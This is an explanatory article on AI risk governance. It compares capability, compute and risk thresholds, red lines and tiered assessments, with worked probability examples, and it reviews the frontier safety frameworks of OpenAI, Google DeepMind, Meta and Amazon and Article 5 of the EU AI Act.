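# Thresholds, red lines and tiered risk assessments for AI, and how if-then commitments work

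## What thresholds, red lines and tiered risk assessments are

Thresholds, red lines and tiered risk assessments are rules for deciding when the risk from an artificial intelligence (AI) system calls for action and what that action should be. A threshold is a stated level of capability, risk or computing power that triggers a required action. Under a strict threshold, the developer must stop work until safeguards are ready. A red line is a prohibition that applies regardless of the benefits of crossing it. A tiered risk assessment sorts systems into levels of risk and attaches heavier duties to higher levels. AI companies write such rules into their own policies, and governments write them into laws and international declarations.

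Many of these rules apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), voluntary promises by sixteen companies, define frontier AI as general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Under this definition, a model leaves the frontier when more capable ones appear. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 instead sets a fixed threshold, covering models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026). A regulator can check the amount of computation without testing the model, but it is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

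### Capability, hazard and risk

The rules depend on distinguishing capabilities, hazards and risks, which people confuse in everyday speech. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a capability as a task that a person or system can perform, and how competently, under specific conditions. It defines a hazard as an event or activity with the potential to cause harm, and risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. For example, a model's ability to coach a beginner through difficult laboratory work is a capability. A malicious person using that coaching is a hazard. The risk is how likely an outbreak is to follow, combined with how many people it would hurt.

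Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, insist on the point: capabilities are sources of risk, and harm also depends on who uses the model and how well the target can defend itself. (Usage is not uniform. The same paper elsewhere equates hazards with a model's latent capabilities.)

A hypothetical example shows the difference. Suppose that 100 people a year try to make a certain weapon and that, without AI, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. The expected number of successes is 0.01 a year. A model that raises each person's chance to one in 1,000 increases that number to 0.1, adding 0.09. If the developer then installs safeguards that keep 90 of the 100 people from getting the model's help, the expected number falls to 0.019, with 0.01 from the ten who still get help and 0.009 from the other 90. The safeguards reduce the risk the model adds from 0.09 to 0.009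 without changing its capabilities.

The safeguards in this example are mitigations, which are measures that lower risk. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. They also filter inputs and outputs, and protect the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine its behaviour) from theft. Many of these measures change the system (the model together with its filters, interface and other software) without changing the model itself. The risk that remains after mitigation, 0.009 in this example, is the residual risk.

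A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. It may be a set of exam questions or an uplift study, in which researchers compare people who have the model with people who have only, say, the internet. It supplies one term of the sum above. Estimates of how many people would try, and how often the safeguards would fail, have to come from elsewhere. This is awkward for the whole field because people care about risk, but developers can most readily test capability before release.

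### The three rules

A threshold has the form "if *x* reaches *t*, stop until mitigation *m* is in place", where *x* is whatever the rule measures. In a capability threshold, *x* is something the model can do. In a risk threshold, it is the likelihood of a harm of a given size, and in a compute threshold, it is the number of operations used in training. The term is also commonly used more loosely. *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes thresholds as predefined points at which a model needs deeper inspection and, only in some cases, stronger safeguards.

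A red line has the form "never *x*", with no *m* and no term for benefits. The IPU, the international organisation of national parliaments, describes the red lines that campaigners want as "categorical prohibitions" on what people may build or use an AI system to do.

In a tiered assessment, the duties are a step function of *x*. With three tiers and boundaries at *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>2</sub>, a developer owes:

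- duties *D*<sub>1</sub> if *x* is below *t*<sub>1</sub>;
- duties *D*<sub>2</sub> if *x* is at least *t*<sub>1</sub> but below *t*<sub>2</sub>;
- duties *D*<sub>3</sub> if *x* is *t*<sub>2</sub> or more.

Duties stay the same as *x* rises within a tier but increase sharply at the boundary, so two nearly identical systems on either side of it can have quite different duties attached to them.

### One model under each rule

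Suppose a company wants to know whether a model it has trained would help novices make a biological weapon. It recruits people without relevant training and sets them harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the hard steps. Those with the model do somewhat better than those with only the internet. Chance might explain part of the gap, so the model gives novices some help, but nobody can tell exactly how much.

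Suppose first that the company's own policy has a threshold like the one in Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The model crosses it if it could advise a malicious actor well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The company may then deploy the model only where a determined actor would reliably fail to get that advice, and must store the weights where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them. If it cannot yet do these things, it should neither deploy the model nor keep it. The modest result in the laboratory does not prove that the model has crossed the threshold, but Karnofsky proposes a buffer, so the company acts when tests suggest that the capability is near. It therefore delays the release until its engineers finish the filters and the security work. Several developers did much the same in 2025. Bengio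 and colleagues report that these developers could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices, and released them with additional safeguards.

Suppose a law forbids AI that helps non-experts make biological weapons. A regulator or court must decide whether "some help" counts, and the answer depends on exactly what the law forbids. If it forbids the capability, filters are not enough, because the model still has the capability behind them. The company must remove the capability or withhold the model. If the law forbids a deployed system from giving such help, good filters may be enough. If it forbids only the use, the company may sell the model, and the person who misuses it is the offender. This last type of law is the most common. Across the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, prohibitions deal with what an actor does with a system nearly four times as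 often as with what a system can do, and such prohibitions can be enforced only after harm has occurred.

Doubt about the test result is harder to handle under a red line, since the rule has no middle setting. The outcome depends largely on who has the burden of proof. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of scientists' meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), says developers should have to demonstrate convincingly that they will not cross the line, for example through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs. An ambiguous result would then keep the model off the market, whereas it would let the model through if the regulator had to prove a crossing.

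Under a tiered assessment, the model probably falls in a middle tier. Bengio and colleagues summarise, for instance, the framework of the Abu Dhabi company G42, which has four levels of safeguards, from basic ones at Level 1 to maximum security at Level 4. Level 2 already requires real-time monitoring, prompt filtering and access controls. The company in the example meets the requirements for its model's level and carries on. If the assessor is unsure, the cautious choice is the higher level, and a mistake then leads to some unnecessary monitoring. Better evidence later can move the model up or down.

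| | Threshold | Red line | Tiered assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | If *x* reaches *t*, stop until *m* is in place | Never *x* | Duties rise in steps with *x* |
| Who acts | The developer, under its own policy or a law | A government or treaty body sets the ban; developers or users must obey it | A developer or regulator assigns the level |
| What happens to the example model | Release waits for safeguards | No release, if the ban covers the capability and the help counts | Release goes ahead with the duties of its level |
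| Can it be undone? | Yes, when the safeguards are ready | Only by removing the capability or changing the rule | Yes, by reclassifying the model |
| If the test is unclear | A buffer makes the developer act early | The burden of proof decides | The assessor can choose the higher level |

### Where the rules overlap

The instruments in the table overlap. Every boundary in a tiered assessment is a threshold, and a single threshold creates two tiers. Bengio and colleagues list "risk thresholds/risk tiers" as one method. A top tier may also be a prohibition. The EU AI Act, for example, sorts AI systems by risk and bans those in its class of "unacceptable risk".

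A red line is a threshold that no mitigation would satisfy, which is why people so often use one term for the other. In the UK government press release that announced the Seoul commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Beth Barnes of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, welcomed the companies' agreement to set out "red lines". She described these as the points where development would be unacceptably dangerous "without adequate mitigation". They are therefore thresholds, since adequate mitigation would allow development to continue. Until someone knows how to build the required mitigation, a threshold stops a developer as completely as a red line would, but it also gives the developer a reason to invent that mitigation.

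Red lines also need thresholds to work. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a public appeal launched in September 2025, asks governments for "clear and verifiable red lines" and for "shared thresholds" that would hold all providers of advanced AI accountable. That December, experts met in London for the session behind The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026). They began with risks that nobody should permit and soon turned to the problems of measuring them. To tell whether a system had crossed a line on manipulation, they suggested uplift studies, which would require agreement on how much uplift is too much.

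However, one researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) warned that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the abstract danger behind it. In the weapons example, a ban on models that score above 80 per cent on some virology exam would be easy to enforce but only loosely connected to weapons. Thresholds have this problem too, but there a badly chosen test leads to a delay or an unneeded safeguard, whereas under a red line it can rule out a harmless model for good or leave a dangerous one lawful.

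### Where the rules came from

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, based its tiered "AI safety levels" loosely on US biosafety levels, which prescribe stricter laboratory precautions for more dangerous organisms.

Numerical risk limits come from engineering. Jackson and colleagues trace the method to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its analysts broke a catastrophic reactor failure into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined these into an estimate for the whole failure. Regulators could then set a limit on that estimate. According to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, US operators must show that the chance of core damage stays below 10<sup>-4</sup> per reactor-year (one in 10,000 for each year a reactor runs) and the chance of a large radioactive release stays below 10<sup>-6</sup>. In aviation,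 the US regulator wants critical system failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator relies less on numbers. Each operator submits a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe enough. The operator must also show that any further reduction in risk would cost far more than it was worth.

Behrens and Özcan found that in these industries a government agency decides how much risk is acceptable and the operator has to prove that it stays within the limit. In AI, by contrast, they found mainly companies governing themselves. AI companies' safety policies also typically contain no explicit quantitative limit on risk, according to Bengio and colleagues. A technical reason for this is that the reactor method works when engineers can list in advance the ways a machine may fail, and Jackson and colleagues argue that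 nobody can do this for a general-purpose model at work in an open-ended world. This is a good reason to distrust a figure such as 10<sup>-6</sup> for an AI model, but it doesn't justify letting the developer decide what risk the public should bear.

The idea of red lines comes from arms control. The treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines rest on the judgement that some categories of risk are intolerable, so states should prohibit them rather than try to manage them.

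AI companies began to combine these ideas in 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. Such documents, now usually called frontier safety frameworks, set out how a developer will manage severe risks from its most capable models. Their core is what Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, calls an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays work until they are.

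At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks. They included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", to explain how it had chosen them, and to give specific examples of intolerable situations. The companies would develop and deploy a model further only if they judged the residual risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold.

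The text requires that it be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but it leaves companies free to decide almost everything else. A company may define its thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other relevant factors, and it consults its home government only "as appropriate". The UK government announced that ministers from 27 nations had agreed at the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds, but the companies did not have to wait for those. They had agreed on the form a threshold should take, and each would set its own level in a framework due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

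## Thresholds that stop work until safeguards are ready

The Seoul commitments let each company choose whether its thresholds would measure the computing power used to train a model, what the model can do, or how much harm it is likely to cause. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), training compute is a very rough proxy for capability, and capability is a better but still imperfect proxy for risk. Compute is the easiest of the three to measure and risk is the hardest. A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, but can test capabilities only once there is a model, and can at best estimate the risk.

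### Computing power

A developer can estimate training compute before a run starts, because it already knows the size of the model and the amount of training data. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 200 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × 10<sup>13</sup> = 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

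That model would just exceed the threshold in the EU AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its hardware. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Companies developing models above it had to notify the government before development, report who held the weights and how they protected them, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 uses the same figure and requires large developers of models above it to publish their own thresholds for catastrophic risk.

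These thresholds bring scrutiny and paperwork, but none of them stops anyone from training or releasing a model. Koessler and colleagues think compute thresholds are good for this purpose, as an initial filter that picks out models worth a closer look. OpenAI also keeps compute and capability thresholds separate. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for legal compliance, depends on the compute thresholds in law, while its older Preparedness Framework uses capability thresholds instead.

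*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) put 98 statements to 166 specialists from government, business, universities and civil society in September and October 2024. Respondents widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable, but they disagreed about what other role it should have. Some valued a figure that outsiders can verify, while others expected companies to game it or expected it to go out of date quickly.

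Later evidence has favoured the sceptics. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Meta's new model, Muse Spark, matched the capabilities of its predecessor, Llama 4 Maverick, with "over an order of magnitude less compute". An order of magnitude is also the gap between the EU and US thresholds. A successor to the 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> model above with the same abilities and a tenth of the compute would fall well below the EU threshold. Legislators could lower that threshold to 10<sup>24</sup>, but it would then also cover older and less efficient models that cannot do anything dangerous.

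Reinforcement learning causes a different problem. A developer takes a model that has already learned to predict text, has it attempt many problems, and adjusts its weights to favour whatever worked. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from such techniques, applied after the initial training. A regulator can add these operations to the total, but an operation used to practise mathematics doesn't add the same amount of capability as one used to predict text, so a given total no longer corresponds to a given level of ability. The training total also excludes computing power used at inference, when a model works through intermediate steps before it answers, so users can get more out of a model below the threshold by letting it run for longer.

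More initial training still makes models better, as Bengio and colleagues also note. It therefore remains reasonable to examine a model because its count is high, though a low count is much weaker evidence that a model is harmless.

### Capability

Capability thresholds avoid the efficiency problem because they apply to any model that reaches a dangerous ability, however efficiently it was trained. By December 2025 twelve companies had published frontier safety policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists capability thresholds among the components they share. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), most companies use slight variations on one test for biological weapons: whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other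 available resources.

The weakness of capability thresholds is that capability is only one part of risk. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies mostly ask whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and neglect how likely that is, which can make a threshold needlessly strict. A threshold can also be too lax if there are more attackers than the company assumed.

Thresholds can also be too vague. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) compared the cyber thresholds that companies had published and found that many rely on undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant". The thresholds often didn't make clear whether the company had a novice or an expert attacker in mind. Jackson and colleagues also thought that the thresholds focus too much on spectacular feats, such as breaking into a fully patched network from start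 to finish without human help, and could miss the ways AI gradually improves ordinary attacks.

Some companies do give numbers. Magic, a developer of coding models, sets one of its thresholds at a tenfold cut in what it costs an expert attacker to find new vulnerabilities or break critical infrastructure. xAI defines catastrophic misuse as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, suggested that a model might count as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out cyber operations. OpenAI later removed that figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why. Without a number, a company decides what "significant" means after it has seen the test results, when it has a product waiting to be released.

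### The argument for risk thresholds, and against deciding by them

Britain's nuclear regulator relies less on numbers than its US counterpart, but it does set risk thresholds. It treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 10<sup>-4</sup> and as broadly acceptable below 10<sup>-6</sup>. Between these levels, the operator must weigh further reductions against their cost. A similar threshold for AI might limit how much a model may raise the probability that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

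Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the more principled instrument. These thresholds concern harm itself, so a capability that turns out to be harmless can't trigger one. Thresholds for biology and cybersecurity can use the same unit, such as expected deaths, which helps a company avoid spending heavily on a small risk while neglecting a larger one. Risk thresholds also leave the developer free to find a cheaper or better safeguard. And because the limit must be set in advance, a company can't decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate.

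The main objection is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and no single group has all the relevant knowledge. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence about who might want to attack. The people who produce an estimate also have a reason to make it low if it decides whether a product ships. Fixing the limit early removes the temptation to move it later, but makes underestimating the risk more tempting. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors judge the separate steps of an attack, or having regulators check the estimates.

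Other industries offer little guidance on what level of risk to set as the threshold. Koessler and colleagues cite a review of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people, in which the yearly probability that authorities accept ranges from 10<sup>-6</sup>, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to 10<sup>-11</sup>, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. These limits differ by a factor of 100,000, though both countries are rich and cautious. The choice of threshold depends on how people value the benefits of an activity, what safety costs and who bears the danger, so Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to make it.

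The respondents to the 2024 survey thought that neither governments nor companies should set thresholds alone. They also agreed that conflicts of interest could distort the process and that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not. Schuett and colleagues interpret these results cautiously because they never asked whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that the questionnaire may have implied that thresholds were.

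Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should guide decisions indirectly, by helping to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator first states how much risk is tolerable. It then builds a risk model, which maps the paths from a model's capabilities to the harm, and uses it to work out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit without safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the developer tests the model against it. Koessler and colleagues want the risk estimate to inform the capability threshold but not dictate it. A company might keep a threshold despite an unfavourable estimate because it has good reason to distrust the estimate or because the capability brings substantial benefits. This is sensible given how poor the estimates are, but it gives the company back some of the discretion that a limit set in advance was meant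 to remove.

### From a tolerated risk to a limit on capability

The hypothetical weapon from the previous section can show how the method works. Each year 100 people attempt it, and without AI each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Suppose that society will tolerate a model that adds at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly probability of a successful attack. Call this tolerated addition *T*. Let *N* be the number of attempts, *s* the share of attackers who get the model's help despite the safeguards, and *p*<sub>0</sub> and *p*<sub>1</sub> an attacker's chance of success without and with that help. When the probabilities are small, the risk the model adds is close to *N* × *s* × (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>). The model therefore stays within the limit if

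*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub> ≤ *T* / (*N* × *s*).

With no safeguards, *s* is 1 and the right-hand side is 0.001 / 100 = 0.00001. An attacker's chance may rise from 10 in 100,000 to 11 in 100,000 and no further. If safeguards keep the help from 90 of the 100 attackers, *s* is 0.1 and the chance may double. The same formula gives the safeguards that stronger models need:

| The model multiplies an attacker's chance by | Safeguards must keep its help from |
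|---|---|
| 1.1 | nobody |
| 2 | 90% of attackers |
| 10 | 98.9% of attackers |
| 100 | 99.9% of attackers |

Each row is a capability threshold with its matching mitigation, and all of them follow from one decision about risk.

The developer still has to find out which row its model belongs to, and it cannot measure this directly. A trial would need roughly 235,000 people in each group, all trying to build the weapon, to detect a rise from 10 to 20 successes in 100,000 with a 5 per cent rate of false alarms and an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real effect. The risk model makes the problem manageable by splitting the attack into steps. Koessler and colleagues mention five for biological weapons: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. If the steps are independent and equally hard, each has about a 16 per cent chance of success, since 0.16<sup>5</sup> is about 1 in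 10,000. To double the overall chance, a model that helps with only one step must raise the success rate of that step from 16 to 32 per cent, which a trial with about 110 people in each group could detect. But if the model helps equally with all five steps, a rise from 16 to 18 per cent in each doubles the overall chance, and small trials would miss it.

The answer also depends heavily on inputs that testing the model can't supply, such as the number of attackers and the limit society chooses. If 1,000 people a year make the attempt, a model without safeguards is allowed to raise their chances of success by only 1 per cent, but if ten people do, it is allowed to double them. If society had chosen a limit of 10<sup>-6</sup>, the loosest of the accepted figures in the review above, the permitted rise for 100 attackers would be 0.01 per cent.

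The scope of the limit also matters. US regulators once set a separate limit of 30 × 10<sup>-6</sup> for each of three dangers of a rocket launch (debris, toxic release and blast), then replaced these with a single limit of 10<sup>-4</sup> for all three combined. An AI developer would similarly need to know whether *T* covers one kind of attack or all of them, and its own model or the whole industry's. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing the assumptions behind a threshold than for setting its level.

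### Keeping the estimates up to date

Jackson and colleagues propose using a Bayesian network to handle such uncertain inputs for cyberattacks. This is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity influences another. Every node has a table of probabilities that depends on the nodes pointing to it. When new evidence changes one node, an algorithm recalculates the rest.

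A made-up network for phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, has two nodes. The first is whether the model writes a message of expert quality. The second is whether the recipient falls for it, with a probability of 20 per cent for an expert message and 10 per cent for an ordinary one. An expert estimates that the model reaches expert quality 30 per cent of the time, so the overall chance that the phishing succeeds is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 10 = 13 per cent. The analyst can treat this estimate as worth, say, 20 observations, or 6 expert messages out of 20. Testers then run 80 trials, and the model writes an expert message in 60 of them. The combined total is 66 out of 100, which raises the chance of success to 0.66 × 20 + 0.34 × 10 = 16.6 per cent. If the threshold was 15 per cent, the model has crossed it, and anyone can trace the change to the trials.

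Real networks would have many more nodes, for the attackers' skill, the number of messages they can send and the quality of the filters that catch them. Jackson and colleagues use phishing to show how to break a vague worry into measurable parts, and they don't propose a definite threshold. The method addresses one of their complaints about company thresholds, which is that they treat a model as dangerous on one side of a line and safe on the other, with no probabilities. It doesn't remove the difficulty that Koessler and colleagues identified, because the network relies on expert opinion where data are sparse, and a careful calculation can make a guess look better founded than it is.

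### The dispute over marginal risk

The limit in the worked example applied to marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds to what attackers could do without it. Koessler and colleagues favour using marginal risk wherever AI worsens an existing danger, provided it is stated in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from sharks. In the example, the yearly risk of an attack was already about 1 in 100 without AI, so a limit of 1 in 1,000 on total risk would have ruled out every model, even those that gave attackers no help.

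The dispute is about the baseline, since a company can compare its model with a world that has no generative AI, with the AI already on the market, or with what competitors are about to release. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers only outcomes that people could not achieve with existing tools but without general-purpose AI. Amazon's cyber threshold instead refers to help "beyond other publicly available research or tools", and those tools could well include a competitor's model.

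Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses two baselines. Whether a model reaches a misuse threshold depends on the harm it adds relative to a world without generative AI. When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may also consider other public models. If they are similarly capable and have few mitigations, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google can therefore release a model with lighter safeguards, even though it has crossed the threshold, because similar models are already public.

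This reasoning has some force, because if anyone can download an equally capable model with no safeguards, withholding another one deprives honest users and barely hinders attackers. But every developer can reason the same way. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies also count the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will. Jackson and colleagues object that comparing new models with earlier AI can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal.

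A fixed baseline without AI is a better test of whether a model has crossed a threshold than a comparison with the previous model. Suppose a company forbids any release that doubles attackers' chances of success, and measures each model against the one before. Four successive models that each raise the chances by 80 per cent would all pass, although together they would raise them more than tenfold (1.8<sup>4</sup> is about 10.5). Against the fixed baseline, the second model would already fail. A comparison with competitors' models is relevant only after this test, and only if a specific rival model is available, is equally useful to attackers and lacks safeguards.

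### What the current company thresholds stop

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon all define their thresholds mainly by capability. Meta calls its thresholds "risk thresholds" but attaches no probabilities to them. The companies differ in what happens after a model crosses a threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. In cybersecurity, a High model might automate the discovery and exploitation of operationally useful vulnerabilities, while a Critical model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. Models at either level need adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys them, and Critical models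 also need them during development.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework, notes that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do at Critical, and that in one category, AI self-improvement, reaching High leads only to tighter security. OpenAI had to fill in part of the gap the following year. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published in August, the company applied the same definition of Critical cyber capability to Astra, a model it had not yet released, and could not rule out that Astra met it. OpenAI paused the internal activities involving Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and continued other development under stricter controls.

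Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, from 2025, sets a single Critical Capability Threshold in each of three areas: weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. According to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon’s Nova Premier*, the framework bars Amazon from deploying a frontier model whose capabilities exceed the thresholds. A model reaches the cyber threshold if it would let a moderately skilled person, with roughly an undergraduate's understanding, discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.

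The main thresholds in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, from April 2026, are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The new version adds lower Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Google also sets "alert thresholds" below the critical levels to leave a buffer between assessments. When a model reaches a level for misuse, Google must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before external release, but not before internal use or further development. For models that could speed up AI research or undermine human control, the requirement also covers high-risk internal use. These deployment safeguards don't have to be ready for training to continue in either case. A separate condition on the security of the weights also applies to further development, though Google can meet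 it by judging that its existing protection is adequate.

A model reaches Google's first level for accelerating AI research when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. Google can therefore record that a model has reached this level only after the acceleration has happened. The level cannot prevent the first such acceleration, though an alert threshold may give some warning.

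Meta's 2026 framework also has High and Critical levels. Meta rates a model High if its deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario that ends in catastrophe, such as a small group of people with modest skills making a known chemical or biological weapon. Meta may then release the model only with safeguards that bring the risk down to "moderate or lower". It rates a model Critical if continuing to develop it could contribute to such a scenario, or if its deployment would uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Meta may then continue development only if the catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels".

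The earlier version was blunter. Meta wrote there that if a model reached the critical threshold and it could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". The new text replaces that promise with a reference to a table of measures. A halt still follows if the safeguards fail, but Meta no longer announces it as the default. In another respect the new version is stricter. The old cyber scenario involved breaking into a network with state-of-the-art protection, whereas the new one requires only the protection typical of such networks, so a less capable model can qualify. (The new scenario does add that the break-in must cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.)

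| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | April 2025; definition of Critical cyber capability still in use in August 2026 | April 2026 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Does crossing stop training? | At Critical, until safeguards are adequate | Only if security is inadequate | At Critical, unless the risk is acceptable | The rule concerns deployment |
| Does it stop internal use? | At Critical, where safeguards fall short | High-risk uses only, for AI research and loss of control | At Critical, through limits on development and access | The rule concerns deployment |
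| Does it stop release? | Yes, until safeguards are adequate | Yes, until the remaining risk is acceptable | Yes, until the risk is moderate or lower | Yes |
| When does the test apply? | Before mitigations | Before mitigations, with a second assessment after them | Before mitigations, with a second assessment after them | Before mitigations |

All four companies judge whether a model has crossed a threshold by what it could do without safeguards. Leaving safeguards out of this test matters because they can fail, and anyone who steals the weights can remove them. Meta's rule is slightly muddled because one of the two ways a model can reach Critical depends on whether mitigation is possible, which Meta can hardly know before trying.

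Companies exercise most of their discretion in the second assessment, after mitigations. In standard risk management, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, and only then analyses the risk and compares it with those criteria (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). Google fixes its capability levels in advance but gives no figure for how much remaining risk is "acceptable". Its internal reviewers judge that case by case, following the framework's instruction to balance safety with innovation. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new tracked levels but criticises this reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Meta at least names a target for release, "moderate or lower", but its own officers decide whether a model has met it. At either company,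 then, a model can cross a threshold that everyone agrees on and still ship on schedule if the company's own staff are satisfied with the safeguards.

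## Red lines that forbid a capability, use or behaviour outright

A red line removes this second assessment. A developer cannot get permission by improving its filters or showing that the system would cure diseases. It can only argue that the red line does not cover its system.

A developer can meet even a very strict risk threshold by adding safeguards, but safeguards make no difference to an outright ban. Suppose a rule forbids releasing any model that adds more than one in a million to the yearly probability of a catastrophe. A model that would add one in 10,000 without safeguards can still pass if its safeguards remove 99 per cent of the risk. If the law instead bans models of that kind, the model is illegal even with those safeguards. A legislature can later repeal the ban, but a company cannot make an exception on its own.

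Some proposals called prohibitions are therefore thresholds. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). The prohibition would last until the public strongly supported such development and most scientists agreed that developers could keep it safe and under control. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues quote this statement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and draft a treaty to put it into practice. They expect that the conditions might take decades to meet, but meeting them would lift the ban.

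The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill before the US Congress, combines a red line with a threshold. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, as the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

A red line can forbid a use of AI, such as scoring citizens. It can also forbid something a system does or is able to do, such as copying itself, or forbid building a certain kind of system.

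### Banned uses: Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has applied since February 2025 and covers the Act's highest risk class. As adopted in 2024, it bans eight practices. Nobody may sell or use AI that manipulates people, or exploits weaknesses such as age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm. Nobody may use AI to predict that a person will commit a crime solely from a personality profile. Companies may not build face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet or CCTV, or use biometric data to infer someone's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation. Employers and schools may not use AI to read emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The remaining two bans cover social scoring and live biometric identification by police in public places.

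The ban on social scoring covers systems that rate people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies only if the score leads to people being treated badly, either in a context unrelated to the one the data came from or in a way that is unjustified or out of proportion to their behaviour. A bank can therefore probably refuse a loan because its software counted the applicant's missed repayments, but a city probably cannot deny someone a school place because its software lowered their score for parking fines. The ban has no exception for scoring that works well or saves public money.

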